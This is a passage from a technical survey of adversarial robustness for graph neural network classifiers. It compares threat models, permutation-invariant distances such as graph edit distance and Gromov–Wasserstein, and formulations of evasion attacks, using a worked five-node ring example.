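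The ring shows why this can matter. One chord raises s to at most 2, and deletions can only lower s, so the classifier withstands one addition combined with any number of deletions, but it can fail after two additions alone. The robustness radius of 1 does not show this difference because it counts additions and deletions equally.

With several budgets, a single number cannot describe robustness. A classifier that withstands one addition and five deletions also withstands one addition and three deletions. But the graphs reachable with one addition and five deletions do not include all those reachable with two additions, or vice versa, so robustness to one set does not imply robustness to the other. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore describe the limit of a certificate by listing the budget combinations at which it fails but would hold if any of the budgets were smaller.

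They also address attacks on many nodes of one network at once. All the predictions depend on the same changed graph, and an edge that helps the attacker against one node may have to be absent to fool another. Certifying each node separately ignores this conflict and overstates what the attacker can do. On Citeseer, a citation network, the average number of certifiable feature changes rose from 7 to 351 when the certificate required a single changed graph and took into account which parts of it affect each prediction. This conflict does not arise for whole-graph classifiers, which make only one prediction per graph.

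### Feature changes and attacker-controlled nodes

Some threat models let the attacker change node features. Liu and colleagues, whose definition covers whole graphs as well as single nodes, restrict each feature of each node to an interval. Intervals suit measured quantities, but for features that are only present or absent, it is more natural to limit the number of changes. For single-node attacks, Zügner and colleagues limit the number of changed feature entries plus the number of flipped edges to a joint budget Δ. In a citation network whose features record the words in each paper, adding a word then uses as much of the budget as adding a citation, although there is no particular reason why the two should be equally difficult.

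Zügner and colleagues also restrict which nodes the attacker can reach. They distinguish the target, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from a set of attacker nodes. The attacker can change only the features of attacker nodes, and every flipped edge must have an attacker node on at least one end. If the target is the only attacker node, the attack is direct. If the target is not an attacker node, it is an "influencer attack". A whole-graph attack has no target node, but the restriction still makes sense there, for instance when someone has hijacked a few accounts in a social network. For edge changes, the restriction means that F contains every pair with at least one attacker node.

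Schuchardt and colleagues instead limit the number of attacker nodes to σ and let the attacker choose which ones. No single F can express this rule, because whether one flip is admissible depends on where the other flips are. With σ = 1, all flips must meet at one node. On the ring at a global budget of 2, this leaves the five adversarial graphs whose chords share a node, the same five that a local budget of 1 excludes. Each constraint alone halves the number of adversarial graphs. Together they allow only one flip, so no adversarial graphs remain.

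### Injected nodes

All the sets so far keep the original nodes. Under node injection, the attacker adds new nodes and links them to existing ones, while the original edges stay as they are. *PEANUT*, which covers both single-node and whole-graph tasks, writes the changed adjacency matrix in four blocks:

```
   A      Av
   Avᵀ    0
```

A is the original matrix, Av contains the links between old and new nodes, and the block of zeros means the new nodes have no links to each other. By default, all features of the new nodes are 0. The budget limits the sum of the squared entries in Av. If every entry is 0 or 1, this sum is the number of new edges, but the attack in *PEANUT* also uses fractional edge weights. A system that accepts only ordinary edges would reject a graph with fractional weights, and *PEANUT* reports that filtering the input prevents much of the worst damage.

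The ring classifier is also vulnerable to injection. Suppose the attacker adds a sixth node with feature 1 and links it to three ring nodes. The new node and its three neighbours then have degree 3 and contribute 1 each to s, so s = 4 and the prediction changes to "bipartite". The graph still contains the original ring, so it is not bipartite. Two links would not be enough, since s would only reach 2. If the new node's feature is 0, it adds nothing to its neighbours' sums and has to be linked to all five ring nodes, which gives s = 5 − 2 = 3.

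*PEANUT* presents node injection as more realistic than editing existing edges, because an attacker in a social network, citation graph or recommendation system usually cannot alter other people's accounts or links but can create fake accounts. The argument is convincing for those systems but not for every whole-graph task. Adding an atom to a molecule produces a different compound, just as adding a bond does.

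### Rewiring

*Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (2019) proposes a different edit, rewiring, for attacks on whole-graph classifiers. In each step, the attacker deletes the edge between nodes v₁ and v₂ and adds one between v₁ and v₃. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that v₃ must lie within two edges of v₁. Rewiring preserves the numbers of nodes and edges and the sum of all degrees, although v₂ loses a neighbour and v₃ gains one.

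Rewiring is meant to be harder to notice than adding and deleting edges separately. According to Jin and colleagues, it has a provably smaller effect on algebraic connectivity and effective graph resistance, two measures of how well connected a graph is.

Preserving these totals does not preserve the true class, however. One rewiring step, which counts as two flips, can turn the ring into 20 different graphs, of which ten are bipartite and ten are not. For example, replacing edge 1–2 with 1–4 creates a triangle, so the graph is still not bipartite. Replacing it with 1–3 creates a four-node ring with node 2 attached to it, which is bipartite. The classifier predicts "not bipartite" for all 20, so one rewiring step produces no adversarial graphs here but ten cases of over-robustness.

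### The degree-distribution test

Zügner and colleagues try to define "unnoticeable" statistically. They say this is difficult because edges are discrete and nobody can check a large graph by eye, as one can with an image. They argue that a budget alone may not be enough, especially if it is large, and add a test of the degree distribution to their threat model for single nodes.

Node degrees in many real networks roughly follow a power law, where the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to x^(−α) for a constant α, and a few nodes have very many neighbours. The test checks whether the degrees before and after the attack could come from the same power law.

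1. Estimate α for the original graph, for the changed graph and for both lists of degrees combined. The estimate uses only nodes with at least d_min neighbours. If there are n of them, with degrees d₁ to dₙ, then α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) ).
2. Calculate the log-likelihood of the degrees under one shared power law, l(H₀), and under two separate ones, l(H₁).
3. Calculate Λ = 2·l(H₁) − 2·l(H₀), which is close to 0 if one shared power law fits about as well as two.
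4. Accept the changed graph only if Λ is below about 0.004.

This threshold is far stricter than that of a conventional test at the 5% level, which would accept values up to about 3.84. Zügner and colleagues set the level at 95%, so two untampered samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time. They reason that a person looking for manipulation would rather raise many false alarms than miss a manipulated graph.

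A second test applies to features. The attacker may always remove a word from a paper, but a new word must fit the words already there. The test uses a network in which two words are linked if they have occurred together in some paper. A random step starts at a random word of the paper and moves to a random linked word. The attacker may add a word only if the probability that this step reaches it is more than half the highest possible probability.

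Suppose a paper contains two words, a specialised one with 4 links and a common one with 20. A new word linked to both has the maximum probability, ½ × (1/4 + 1/20) = 0.15, and the threshold is half of that, 0.075. A word linked only to the specialised word has probability 0.125 and passes, but one linked only to the common word has probability 0.025 and fails, because the test gives little weight to words that occur with almost everything.

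The degree test is poorly suited to whole-graph classification. Its comparison with a standard statistical distribution holds only for large samples, but graphs average 17.9 nodes in MUTAG and 32.6 in ENZYMES. Atoms also form only a few bonds each, so molecules lack the long tail of highly connected nodes that a power law describes. Gosch and colleagues observed that, even for single nodes, an attacker can pass the test by swapping the ends of edges. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* noted in 2019 that there was no consensus on how to define an unnoticeable change to a graph, and later criticism of the degree test suggests that there still isn't.

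### Chemical constraints on molecules

In some domains, the subject matter determines which graphs are possible. Atoms can form only a limited number of bonds. *MoFlow* (2020), which describes a model that generates molecules, states the limit for each atom as

sum of bond orders ≤ valence + formal charge,

where a single bond has order 1, a double bond 2 and a triple bond 3. In carbon dioxide, for example, a carbon atom with valence 4 has a double bond to each of two oxygen atoms with valence 2. All three atoms are at their limit, so an attacker cannot add a bond between the two oxygens. Deleting a bond never breaks the inequality, though it can split the molecule in two. Unlike a local budget, this limit depends on the element and on the bonds the atom already has. An added edge also needs a bond order, so a plain edge flip does not fully specify the new molecule.

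Software that processes molecules often checks more than valence. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a check for molecules submitted as both a text string and a graph. A molecule passes if chemistry software can process the string and if the graph rebuilt from the string has the same atoms and bonds as the submitted graph. The paper applies this check to four attack methods that treat molecules as abstract graphs.

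On four molecular data sets, only about 5% to 26% of the edits passed, despite an added step that chose atoms with spare valence and chemically consistent bonds. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 14 percentage points. The methods were poisoning attacks that attach a small pattern to each molecule, so the pass rate for edge flips in an evasion attack could be quite different. Still, the low pass rates are a reason not to assume that an arbitrary edit yields a usable molecule.

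Requiring chemical validity reduces the set of admissible graphs, but some remain. Nguyen and colleagues also built a method around the validity check, and all of its edits passed. A valid edit can still change the true class, because both molecules in an activity cliff can be valid. Passing the check also does not show that a chemist could make the molecule.

This affects how to read robustness results for MUTAG, where Lu and colleagues let the attacker add or remove the edge between any pair of atoms. A certificate that covers every graph the attacker can produce also covers the valid molecules among them. But if a verifier finds a graph that changes the prediction, that graph may not represent a possible molecule.

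### Network traffic an attacker can send

Intrusion detection has a different kind of limit. A detector can represent network traffic as a graph whose nodes are communication endpoints and whose edges are recorded connections, called flows. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2026) studies such a detector, which classifies each flow as benign or malicious and so labels individual edges, not whole graphs or nodes. The study was released in August 2026 as the accepted manuscript of a 2025 IEEE paper.

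Their attacker starts outside the network and has already compromised a host inside it. The attacker knows that a graph-based detector is in use but has no access to its settings, training data or predictions. Nor can the attacker edit the graph directly, because other equipment records the traffic and builds the graph from it. The only way to change the graph is to cause real communication. Galli and colleagues allow three types of edit:

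- additional benign flows from compromised hosts to random hosts;
- additional malicious flows from compromised hosts to random hosts;
- new nodes that take part in benign flows.

All three add something to the graph. The attacker cannot remove a flow once the equipment has recorded it, and the malicious activity must keep its full effect. A deletion-only threat model, common in work on single nodes, would therefore exclude everything this attacker can do.

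The experiments used two public data sets, CTU-13 and TON-IoT, with a separate detector for each of 13 kinds of malicious traffic. Galli and colleagues compared ordinary detectors with hardened ones, which were trained further on data that included benign flows moved to poorly connected nodes. Without an attack, the two had almost equal mean F1 scores, which reflect both missed detections and false alarms: 0.959 and 0.962 on CTU-13, and 0.994 and 0.995 on TON-IoT.

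Adding benign flows reduced detection the most in nearly all cases. Adding nodes had the least effect and reduced detection only when more than 100 were added. Hardening improved detection most for Menti, a botnet in CTU-13. Without an attack, both the ordinary and the hardened detector found all of Menti's malicious flows. When benign flows were added, the average detection rate was 0.027 for the ordinary detector and 0.926 for the hardened one. No hardened detector achieved perfect detection under attack.

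Adding malicious flows had a less regular effect. Detection often recovered once their number passed a certain point, because many malicious flows together form a pattern that is easier to recognise. This is consistent with the rule that a larger budget never helps the defender, because the experiment added a fixed number of flows to random hosts. An attacker with a budget of 20 could stop at 5 and choose the most damaging ones. For the same reason, the detection rate of 0.926 applies to these attacks and is not guaranteed for every graph the attacker could produce.

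### Comparison of the sets

The last column gives the task for which the works above define or test each set.

| Set | What it permits | What it misses | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only, F = E | Removing existing edges | Every attack that adds an edge | Mainly single nodes |
| Add and delete, global budget Δ | Up to Δ flips among the fragile pairs | Differences in how hard or realistic the flips are | Whole graphs and single nodes |
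| Local budget δ | Up to δ flips at each node | Attacks concentrated on one node | Whole graphs and single nodes |
| Degree-dependent local budget | Flips between well-connected nodes | Changes at poorly connected nodes; sometimes every change | Whole graphs |
| Separate budgets | Different limits for additions and deletions | Attacks that exchange one kind of edit for the other | Single nodes |
| Feature intervals or counts | Limited changes to node features | Whether the new features make sense together | Whole graphs and single nodes |
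| Attacker-controlled nodes | Flips with at least one end at a controlled node | Edits between other nodes | Single nodes |
| Node injection | New nodes and their links to old ones | Changes to existing edges | Whole graphs and single nodes |
| Rewiring | Moving one end of an edge to a nearby node | Additions or deletions alone; changes of true class | Whole graphs |
| Degree-distribution test | Flips that barely alter the fitted power law | Edge swaps that leave every degree the same | Single nodes |
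| Chemical validity | Bonds that the atoms can form | Changes in biological activity; whether anyone can make the molecule | Whole graphs |
| Sendable traffic | New flows from compromised hosts, and new nodes | Removal or alteration of recorded flows | Edges |

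## Renumbered graphs and distances between graphs

An adjacency matrix depends on how someone numbered the nodes, but the graph itself does not. Suppose nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of the five-node ring become nodes 1, 3, 5, 2 and 4. Edge 1–2 turns into 1–3, edge 2–3 turns into 3–5, and so on, which gives this matrix:

```
        1  2  3  4  5
   1    0  0  1  1  0
   2    0  0  0  1  1
   3    1  0  0  0  1
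   4    1  1  0  0  0
   5    0  1  1  0  0
```

The graph is still a ring, which now runs 1–3–5–2–4–1. But its edges are the pairs that were chords before, so all ten node pairs have changed. This copy is therefore ten flips from the original, the largest distance possible on five nodes. The ring has 12 different matrices, including the original. Of the other 11, five are four flips from the original, five are six flips away and one is ten flips away.

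Most threat models for whole graphs measure change in this way. For example, *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) limits the number of changed entries in the adjacency and feature matrices. *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification* (Osselin, Kenlay and Dong, 2023) describes existing certificates for graph classifiers as covering a ball around the adjacency matrix whose radius is the number of flips. For the ring, a ball must have a radius of 10 to contain all 12 copies, and a ball of that size contains every graph on five nodes.

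### Permutation invariance

A graph classifier is permutation invariant if renumbering the nodes never changes its prediction. In matrix form, f(P**A**Pᵀ, P**X**) = f(**A**, **X**) for every permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying by P on the left reorders the rows of **A**, and multiplying by Pᵀ on the right reorders the columns in the same way. P also reorders the rows of the feature matrix **X**, so each node keeps its features.

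Standard graph neural networks have this property by design. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields*, define both the aggregation over neighbours and the final pooling as permutation-invariant functions. A sum is one such function, because it does not depend on the order of its terms. Each node therefore keeps the same vector when the graph is renumbered, and the sum of all the node vectors stays the same.

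A small change to the pooling step removes the property. Suppose the ring classifier multiplies the outputs of nodes 1 and 2 by 1.3 before adding the five outputs. No chord joins nodes 1 and 2, so adding a single chord raises s to at most 1.3 + 1 = 2.3, below 2.5. Deleting an edge leaves s at 0. No single edge flip changes the prediction, so the modified classifier counts as robust at a global budget of 1.

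Swapping the numbers of nodes 2 and 3 in the ring with chord 1–3 makes nodes 1 and 2 the two nodes of degree 3, so s = 2.6 and the prediction switches to "bipartite". The swap changes only the numbering, so the graph is still not bipartite, but its matrix is three flips from the original ring's, which exceeds a budget of 1.

### Graph edit distance

Graph edit distance removes this dependence on numbering. For graphs with the same number of nodes, it is the fewest edge flips that turn one graph into a graph isomorphic to the other:

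d̂(**A**, **A**′) = min over P of d(**A**, P**A**′Pᵀ),

where d counts flips. All 12 copies of the ring are at distance 0 from each other, and the renumbered ring with one chord is at distance 1 from the plain ring.

The ten two-chord graphs, which are the ring's adversarial graphs at a global budget of 2, fall into two isomorphism classes. In five, the chords share an endpoint and the degrees are 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. In the other five, the chords cross and the degrees are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. Rotating the ring turns any graph into the others of its class, but no renumbering turns a graph of one class into a graph of the other, because renumbering cannot change the list of degrees. Since s = 4 in both classes, the classifier makes the same mistake on all ten graphs.

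Including the original, 56 matrices lie within two flips of the ring, but they represent only ten graphs. An attacker who knows that the classifier is invariant to renumbering can therefore test ten graphs instead of 56 matrices. An edit-distance budget of 2 allows every numbering of those ten graphs, which is 492 of the 1,024 possible matrices on five nodes. The adversarial share also depends on whether we count matrices (10 of the 55 changed ones) or graphs (2 of the 9 changed ones).

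If nodes have features, the same renumbering has to apply to edges and features. The distance that Abbahaddou and colleagues use is

min over P of { α‖**A** − P**Ã**Pᵀ‖ + β‖**X** − P**X̃**‖ },

where **Ã** and **X̃** belong to the changed graph, and α and β set the relative importance of structure and features. With a separate P for each term, a molecule could match another that has the same bonds and the same atoms but with the atoms in different places. They use the distance in a defence that pulls the predictions for nearby inputs towards each other, which they test on single-node classification.

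### The case for a distance that respects symmetry

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) argue in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that edit distance is the right way to extend a flip count to graphs. Their argument also covers other symmetries, such as rotating a molecule in space. For whole-graph classification, the argument is as follows.

1. The true class does not depend on the numbering. This is a fact about the task and holds whether or not the classifier is invariant.
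2. The distance from the original graph must therefore be the same for every numbering of a changed graph. Otherwise a classifier could count as robust even though renumbering an admissible graph changes its prediction, as with the modified pooling above. A larger flip budget is no solution, because it also admits graphs whose true class is different.
3. Small changes must remain small, so the new distance may never exceed the old one.
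4. The new distance should preserve the old one as far as possible. A distance of 0 between all graphs would satisfy steps 2 and 3, so they choose the largest function that does.

The minimum of d(**A**, P**A**′Pᵀ) over all renumberings P is the only function that meets all these requirements. Let γ be any function that satisfies steps 2 and 3. Then γ(**A**, **A**′) = γ(**A**, P**A**′Pᵀ) ≤ d(**A**, P**A**′Pᵀ) for every P, so γ cannot exceed this minimum. The minimum also satisfies both steps, so it is the largest such function. If d counts flips, the minimum is the graph edit distance.

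The first premise requires knowing the task's symmetries in advance, which Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They note that treating rotated images as equivalent may make sense for pictures of cell nuclei but would confuse a handwritten 6 with a 9. The premise is fairly safe for graphs, because anything important about a node's identity can go into its features, which stay with the node when the graph is renumbered.

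A drawback of the third premise is that edit distance inherits the flip count's failure to track the true class, because any graph that is close in flips is at least as close in edit distance. For example, deleting one edge makes the ring bipartite, but the edit distance is 1, the same as the flip count. Edit distance corrects only the opposite error, in which the flip count places renumbered copies of the same graph far apart.

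In single-node classification, the output is a list with one class per node, and the list should change order when the nodes do. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore undo the renumbering before they compare the two lists.

### When a flip count is enough

If the classifier is permutation invariant, some graph within edit distance Δ changes the prediction exactly when some graph within Δ flips does. Every graph within edit distance Δ is a renumbered copy of some graph within Δ flips, and an invariant classifier gives both the same class. Conversely, every graph within Δ flips is also within edit distance Δ.

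Existing certificates for invariant classifiers therefore also cover every renumbering of the graphs within their flip budgets. The ring classifier's robustness at a budget of 1 extends to all numberings of the plain ring, the path and the ring with one chord. The same reasoning works with local budgets or a restricted set of fragile edges, since it uses only the invariance of the classifier. An adversarial graph within the flip budget is also adversarial under edit distance, and an attack on an invariant classifier gains nothing by searching through renumberings.

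Schuchardt and colleagues also let additions and deletions have different costs. The earlier certificates they build on could only forbid a type of edit or give it a cost of 1. They tested the extended certificates for graph classification on PROTEINS, using a network with one message-passing layer and max-pooling. They measured certified accuracy, the percentage of graphs with both a correct prediction and a certificate. At the same edit-distance budget, certified accuracy averaged 61.2% when a deletion cost 4 and an addition cost 1, and 55.6% with the costs reversed.

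Raising the cost of deletions therefore helped more than raising the cost of additions. On Cora-ML, a single-node task, the cost of deletions had almost no effect. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that the task, the max-pooling or the different kind of graph could explain this, but their experiments do not separate the three.

### An attack that only renumbers nodes

A classifier that depends on node order can fail when a graph's nodes are merely renumbered, which is an edit distance of 0. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin et al., 2021) reports such failures for classifiers of whole graphs. In its threat model, the distance between two graphs is 0 if they are isomorphic and infinite otherwise. The attacker may only use graphs at distance 0 from the original, which all have the same true class.

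They trained a graph convolutional network with one hidden layer of 128 units on three biochemical data sets. Every node had the same features, so only the adjacency matrix carried information. A greedy search then reordered the matrix, at each step keeping the change that most improved the attacker's objective. On average it permuted 15% of the rows.

| Data set | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Fall in percentage points |
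|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 40.6% | 11.9% | 28.7 |
| PROTEINS | 65.4% | 30.1% | 35.3 |
| NCI1 | 68.9% | 21.2% | 47.7 |

A standard graph convolutional network with sum, mean or max pooling cannot produce these results if the attack really renumbers the nodes. The paper does not explain the discrepancy or specify how the network combines its node vectors into one prediction. There are two likely explanations.

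The network may have used the node order, for instance by joining the node vectors end to end and feeding them into a layer with a separate weight for each position. In that case the attack exposed a real flaw, which invariant pooling would remove.

Alternatively, the attack may have changed the graphs. Kuleshov and colleagues describe it as a permutation of the adjacency matrix's rows and equate this with relabelling the nodes, but relabelling must also reorder the columns. Swapping only rows 2 and 3 of the ring's matrix puts a 1 in entries [2,2] and [3,3], which links nodes 2 and 3 to themselves. It also leaves an edge from node 1 to node 2 but none from node 2 to node 1. The result is no longer a ring, so even an invariant classifier may treat it differently.

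The experiment therefore does not show that invariant graph classifiers are vulnerable to renumbering. But before any robustness study, it is useful to renumber some graphs, rows and columns together, and check that the scores stay the same, as this experiment shows.

### Optimal-transport distances

Edit distance matches each node of one graph to exactly one node of the other. Optimal transport allows soft matches. Each of the n nodes holds a mass of 1/n, which it can divide among several nodes of the other graph. The Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy looks for the matching that best preserves the distances inside each graph:

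GW(C, D) = min over P of Σ (C[i,j] − D[p,q])² · P[i,p] · P[j,q].

The sum runs over all i, j, p and q. C[i,j] is the distance between nodes i and j in one graph, D[p,q] is the distance between nodes p and q in the other, and P[i,p] is the mass that moves from i to p. P is no longer a permutation matrix, but each of its rows and columns must add up to 1/n. For isomorphic graphs the discrepancy is 0, because matching each node to its renumbered counterpart preserves every distance.

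Jin, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats*, build a threat model for whole graphs on this idea. (This Jin is not the first author of the 2020 survey.) They define the distance between two nodes as the electrical resistance between them when every edge is a one-ohm resistor. In the five-node ring, neighbours are 0.8 apart (one resistor in parallel with four) and all other pairs are 1.2 apart (two in parallel with three). With these distances, the formula gives the following values.

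| Change to the ring | Edit distance | Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the nodes | 0 | 0 | not bipartite |
| Add one chord | 1 | 0.05 | not bipartite |
| Add two chords that share a node | 2 | 0.11 | not bipartite |
| Add two crossing chords | 2 | 0.13 | not bipartite |
| Delete one edge, add a chord that closes a four-node ring | 2 | 0.17 | bipartite |
| Delete one edge | 1 | 1.50 | bipartite |
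| Delete two edges | 2 | infinite | bipartite |

Adding a chord and deleting an edge are both one flip, but the deletion has about 28 times the discrepancy. It leaves a single route between any two nodes and raises the resistance between the edge's endpoints from 0.8 to 4, whereas a chord only adds a shortcut. More flips can also reduce the discrepancy, as when adding a suitable chord after a deletion lowers it from 1.50 to 0.17. When Jin and colleagues made between one and ten random flips to a molecule from MUTAG, the average discrepancy rose with the number of flips, but not at every step.

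In this example, limiting the discrepancy to 0.15 and the flips to two would admit all ten adversarial graphs and none of the 25 graphs whose true class has changed. This separation is partly luck. A six-node ring is bipartite, so adding a chord that closes a triangle changes its class, but this disturbs the resistances much less than deleting an edge would.

The threat model of Jin and colleagues uses the discrepancy in addition to global and local flip budgets, so the discrepancy only removes graphs from the admissible set. Unlike edit distance, it does not add renumbered copies that lie beyond the flip budget, but this makes no difference for the invariant network they study. The set also contains no disconnected graphs, since the resistance between separate parts is infinite. This restriction is reasonable for molecules, but if the class were the number of connected components, it would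 exclude many of the most relevant edits.

The exact discrepancy is itself intractable to compute, so Jin and colleagues replace it with a variant called the orthogonal Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy. Among matrices rescaled so that their rows and columns sum to 1, the permutation matrices are those that have no negative entries and are orthogonal, meaning that their transpose is their inverse. The usual discrepancy drops the orthogonality requirement, while the variant keeps it and allows negative entries. This makes it possible to compute a good lower bound in a number of steps proportional to n³. Their certificates use a further simplified lower bound, which can only enlarge the set of graphs they cover. Their attack uses an upper bound, so every graph it accepts is within the limit.

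On MUTAG, with a local budget of 1 and global budgets up to 10, the certificate and the attack together settled more than 80% of the graphs. The network had a single linear message-passing layer and was trained to be robust.

The same paper has some evidence on whether graphs that are close by this measure tend to share a class. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier whose only input was the discrepancies between graphs. With resistance distances and the orthogonal variant, it reached 79.8% accuracy on MUTAG, about the same as the 78.8% of an established method for comparing graphs, but only 59.0% on PTC-MR, which records whether compounds cause cancer in male rats. A small discrepancy is therefore weak evidence that the true class has stayed the same, at least on data like PTC-MR.

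### Spectral distances

Another way to ignore the numbering is to compare eigenvalues. The spectrum of a graph is the list of eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix or a related matrix, and renumbering does not affect it. A spectral distance measures how far apart two spectra are, so graphs with similar overall connectivity patterns count as close.

However, different graphs can have the same spectrum. A star with four outer nodes and a four-node ring with a separate fifth node both have adjacency eigenvalues 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2. Their spectral distance is 0, but turning one into the other takes four edge flips. An attacker limited only by spectral distance could therefore swap one for the other.

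*Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (2021) uses the distance in the opposite way. Its evasion attacks try to increase both the classifier's loss and the spectral distance, with a parameter that sets the weight of the distance. A limit on the share of changed edges keeps the attack small. The experiments cover four data sets for classifying single nodes, including Cora and Citeseer, so they do not show whether the approach works for classifying whole graphs.

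### Checking whether a graph is admissible

With a plain flip budget, anyone can check whether a graph is admissible by comparing two matrices entry by entry. The check is harder with edit distance, because deciding whether the distance between two graphs is below a given limit is NP-hard, as Schuchardt and colleagues point out. No known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graphs. Trying all renumberings takes 120 comparisons for five nodes and about 6.4 quadrillion for 18, roughly the size of an average MUTAG molecule, though better algorithms avoid most of these comparisons. Searching for an adversarial graph is already hard with a plain flip budget, and edit distance adds the difficulty of checking admissibility.

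Renumbering mainly causes difficulty for someone who has to judge a graph of unknown origin. An attacker who flips two edges and then shuffles the node numbers can prove that the result is admissible by revealing both steps, but a defender who receives only the shuffled graph must first find a good matching. Soft matchings avoid the search over permutations, but they only approximate edit distance, so certificates based on them may be weaker. Schuchardt and colleagues instead recommend certifying an invariant classifier against plain flips, which gives the guarantee for edit distance without having to compute that distance.

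## The attack as an optimisation problem

An evasion attack on a graph G succeeds if it finds a graph G̃ in T(G) with f(G̃) ≠ f(G). Checking only whether the class has changed gives a search little guidance, because the result is the same for every graph tried until the attack succeeds. The margin shows progress earlier. On the five-node ring, it falls from 2.5 to 0.5 with one chord and to −1.5 with two. Most attacks and verifiers therefore look for the admissible graph with the lowest margin.

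Let y be the class that the classifier predicts for G, and z_c(G̃) the score of class c on a graph G̃. The margin of G̃ and its minimum over the admissible graphs are

m(G̃) = z_y(G̃) − max over c ≠ y of z_c(G̃),

m\* = min over G̃ in T(G) of m(G̃).

The minimum exists because a graph has only finitely many sets of edge flips. Its sign answers the original question, except when there is a tie:

- If m\* < 0, the graph with the lowest margin gives some other class a higher score than y, so the prediction changes.
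- If m\* > 0, class y has the highest score on every admissible graph, so the prediction never changes.
- If m\* = 0, no admissible graph gives another class a strictly higher score, but at least one produces a tie. The answer then depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

A negative minimum does not by itself make the graph adversarial, since the original prediction may have been wrong or the true class may have changed.

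### Edge flips as binary variables

To use a solver, we need to express the attack with variables rather than as a set of graphs. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) attacks classifiers of single nodes, but its notation works equally well for whole graphs. A symmetric matrix **S** has **S**[u,v] = 1 if the attacker flips the pair u, v and 0 otherwise. The changed adjacency matrix is **A** ⊕ **S**, where ⊕ is the exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two entries is 1. A flip therefore adds a missing edge (0 ⊕ 1 = 1) or removes an existing one (1 ⊕ 1 = 0).

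Because the original matrix **A** is fixed, ordinary arithmetic can replace the exclusive or:

**A**[u,v] ⊕ **S**[u,v] = **A**[u,v] + (1 − 2**A**[u,v])·**S**[u,v].

The factor in brackets is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so the new matrix is a linear function of **S**. An undirected graph with N nodes has N(N − 1)/2 variables, one for each pair of nodes. The ring has 10 variables, and a molecule with 18 atoms has 153.

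The standard threat model then becomes a list of linear constraints on these binary variables:

- **S**[u,v] = 0 for every pair outside the fragile edges F;
- Σ **S**[u,v] ≤ Δ, where the sum counts each pair once;
- Σ **S**[u,v] ≤ δ for each node v, where the sum runs over all other nodes u.

Separate budgets for additions and deletions are also linear constraints, since **A** determines which kind of flip each pair allows. The rule that lets the attacker choose σ nodes to control can be written with linear constraints too, by adding one binary variable x_v per node and requiring Σ x_v ≤ σ and **S**[u,v] ≤ x_u + x_v for every pair.

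The margin is the difficult part. For the ring classifier, the problem at global budget Δ is to minimise

2.5 − Σ_v ReLU( Σ_u (1 − 2**A**[u,v])·**S**[u,v] ).

The inner sum is the number of chords added at node v minus the number of ring edges deleted there. ReLU makes the objective non-linear even with a single layer. A second layer would introduce products of unknowns, because both the neighbours' vectors and the matrix entries that multiply them would depend on **S**.

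### Solving the ring by enumeration

With ten pairs and a budget of 2, it is easy to calculate every margin.

| Flips | Graphs | s | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Delete one edge | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Add one chord | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Delete two edges | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Delete one edge, add a chord that shares a node with it | 20 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Delete one edge, add a chord that shares no node with it | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
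| Add two chords | 10 | 4 | −1.5 |

At budget 1 there are 11 graphs, including the original, and the lowest margin is 0.5. At budget 2 there are 56, and the ten two-chord graphs have the lowest margin, −1.5. The robustness radius is therefore 1. Each further chord lowers the minimum by 2, to −7.5 when all five chords are present.

### One chosen class or any other class

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any class other than y, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen class t. For two classes there is no difference. For more, Hojny and colleagues split the untargeted problem by rival class. Taking a minimum over graphs and a minimum over classes gives the same result in either order, so

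m\* = min over c ≠ y of [ min over G̃ in T(G) of ( z_y(G̃) − z_c(G̃) ) ].

A verifier can solve the inner problem once per rival class and keep the lowest value. This takes one problem for MUTAG, which has two classes, and five for ENZYMES, which has six.

The inner problem is not quite a targeted attack, however. Wan and colleagues define their targeted loss as the log-probability of class t minus that of the original class, and their search stops when the loss exceeds 0. Suppose the original class scores 1, class t scores 2 and a third class scores 3. The loss is positive, but the classifier predicts the third class. To guarantee a prediction of t, the attacker must make t beat every other class, which means finding an admissible graph where

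max over c ≠ t of z_c(G̃) − z_t(G̃) < 0.

Testing only one rival class also makes a classifier look more robust than it is. In their experiments, Hojny and colleagues test only the class numbered next after the predicted one. Lu and colleagues call robustness to that one class weak robustness, and measure it alongside robustness to all rival classes. On ENZYMES, with sum aggregation, they ran 3,600 combinations of graph and budget. Against one rival class, 559 were robust and 215 remained unsolved. Against all five, only 160 were robust and 44 remained unsolved. Even if all 44 were robust, the one-class test would overstate the number of robust cases by a factor of at least 2.7. On MUTAG, which has only two classes, the tests are the same and both found 58 robust cases.

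### Four different tasks

Attack papers and verification papers use similar formulas for tasks that establish different things.

| Task | What a solution establishes | Solution for the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Find any admissible graph with a negative margin | The classifier is not robust at this budget | Any two-chord graph, at budget 2 |
| Find the admissible graph with the lowest margin | The exact value of m\*, and so whether the classifier is robust | A one-chord graph at budget 1, a two-chord graph at budget 2 |
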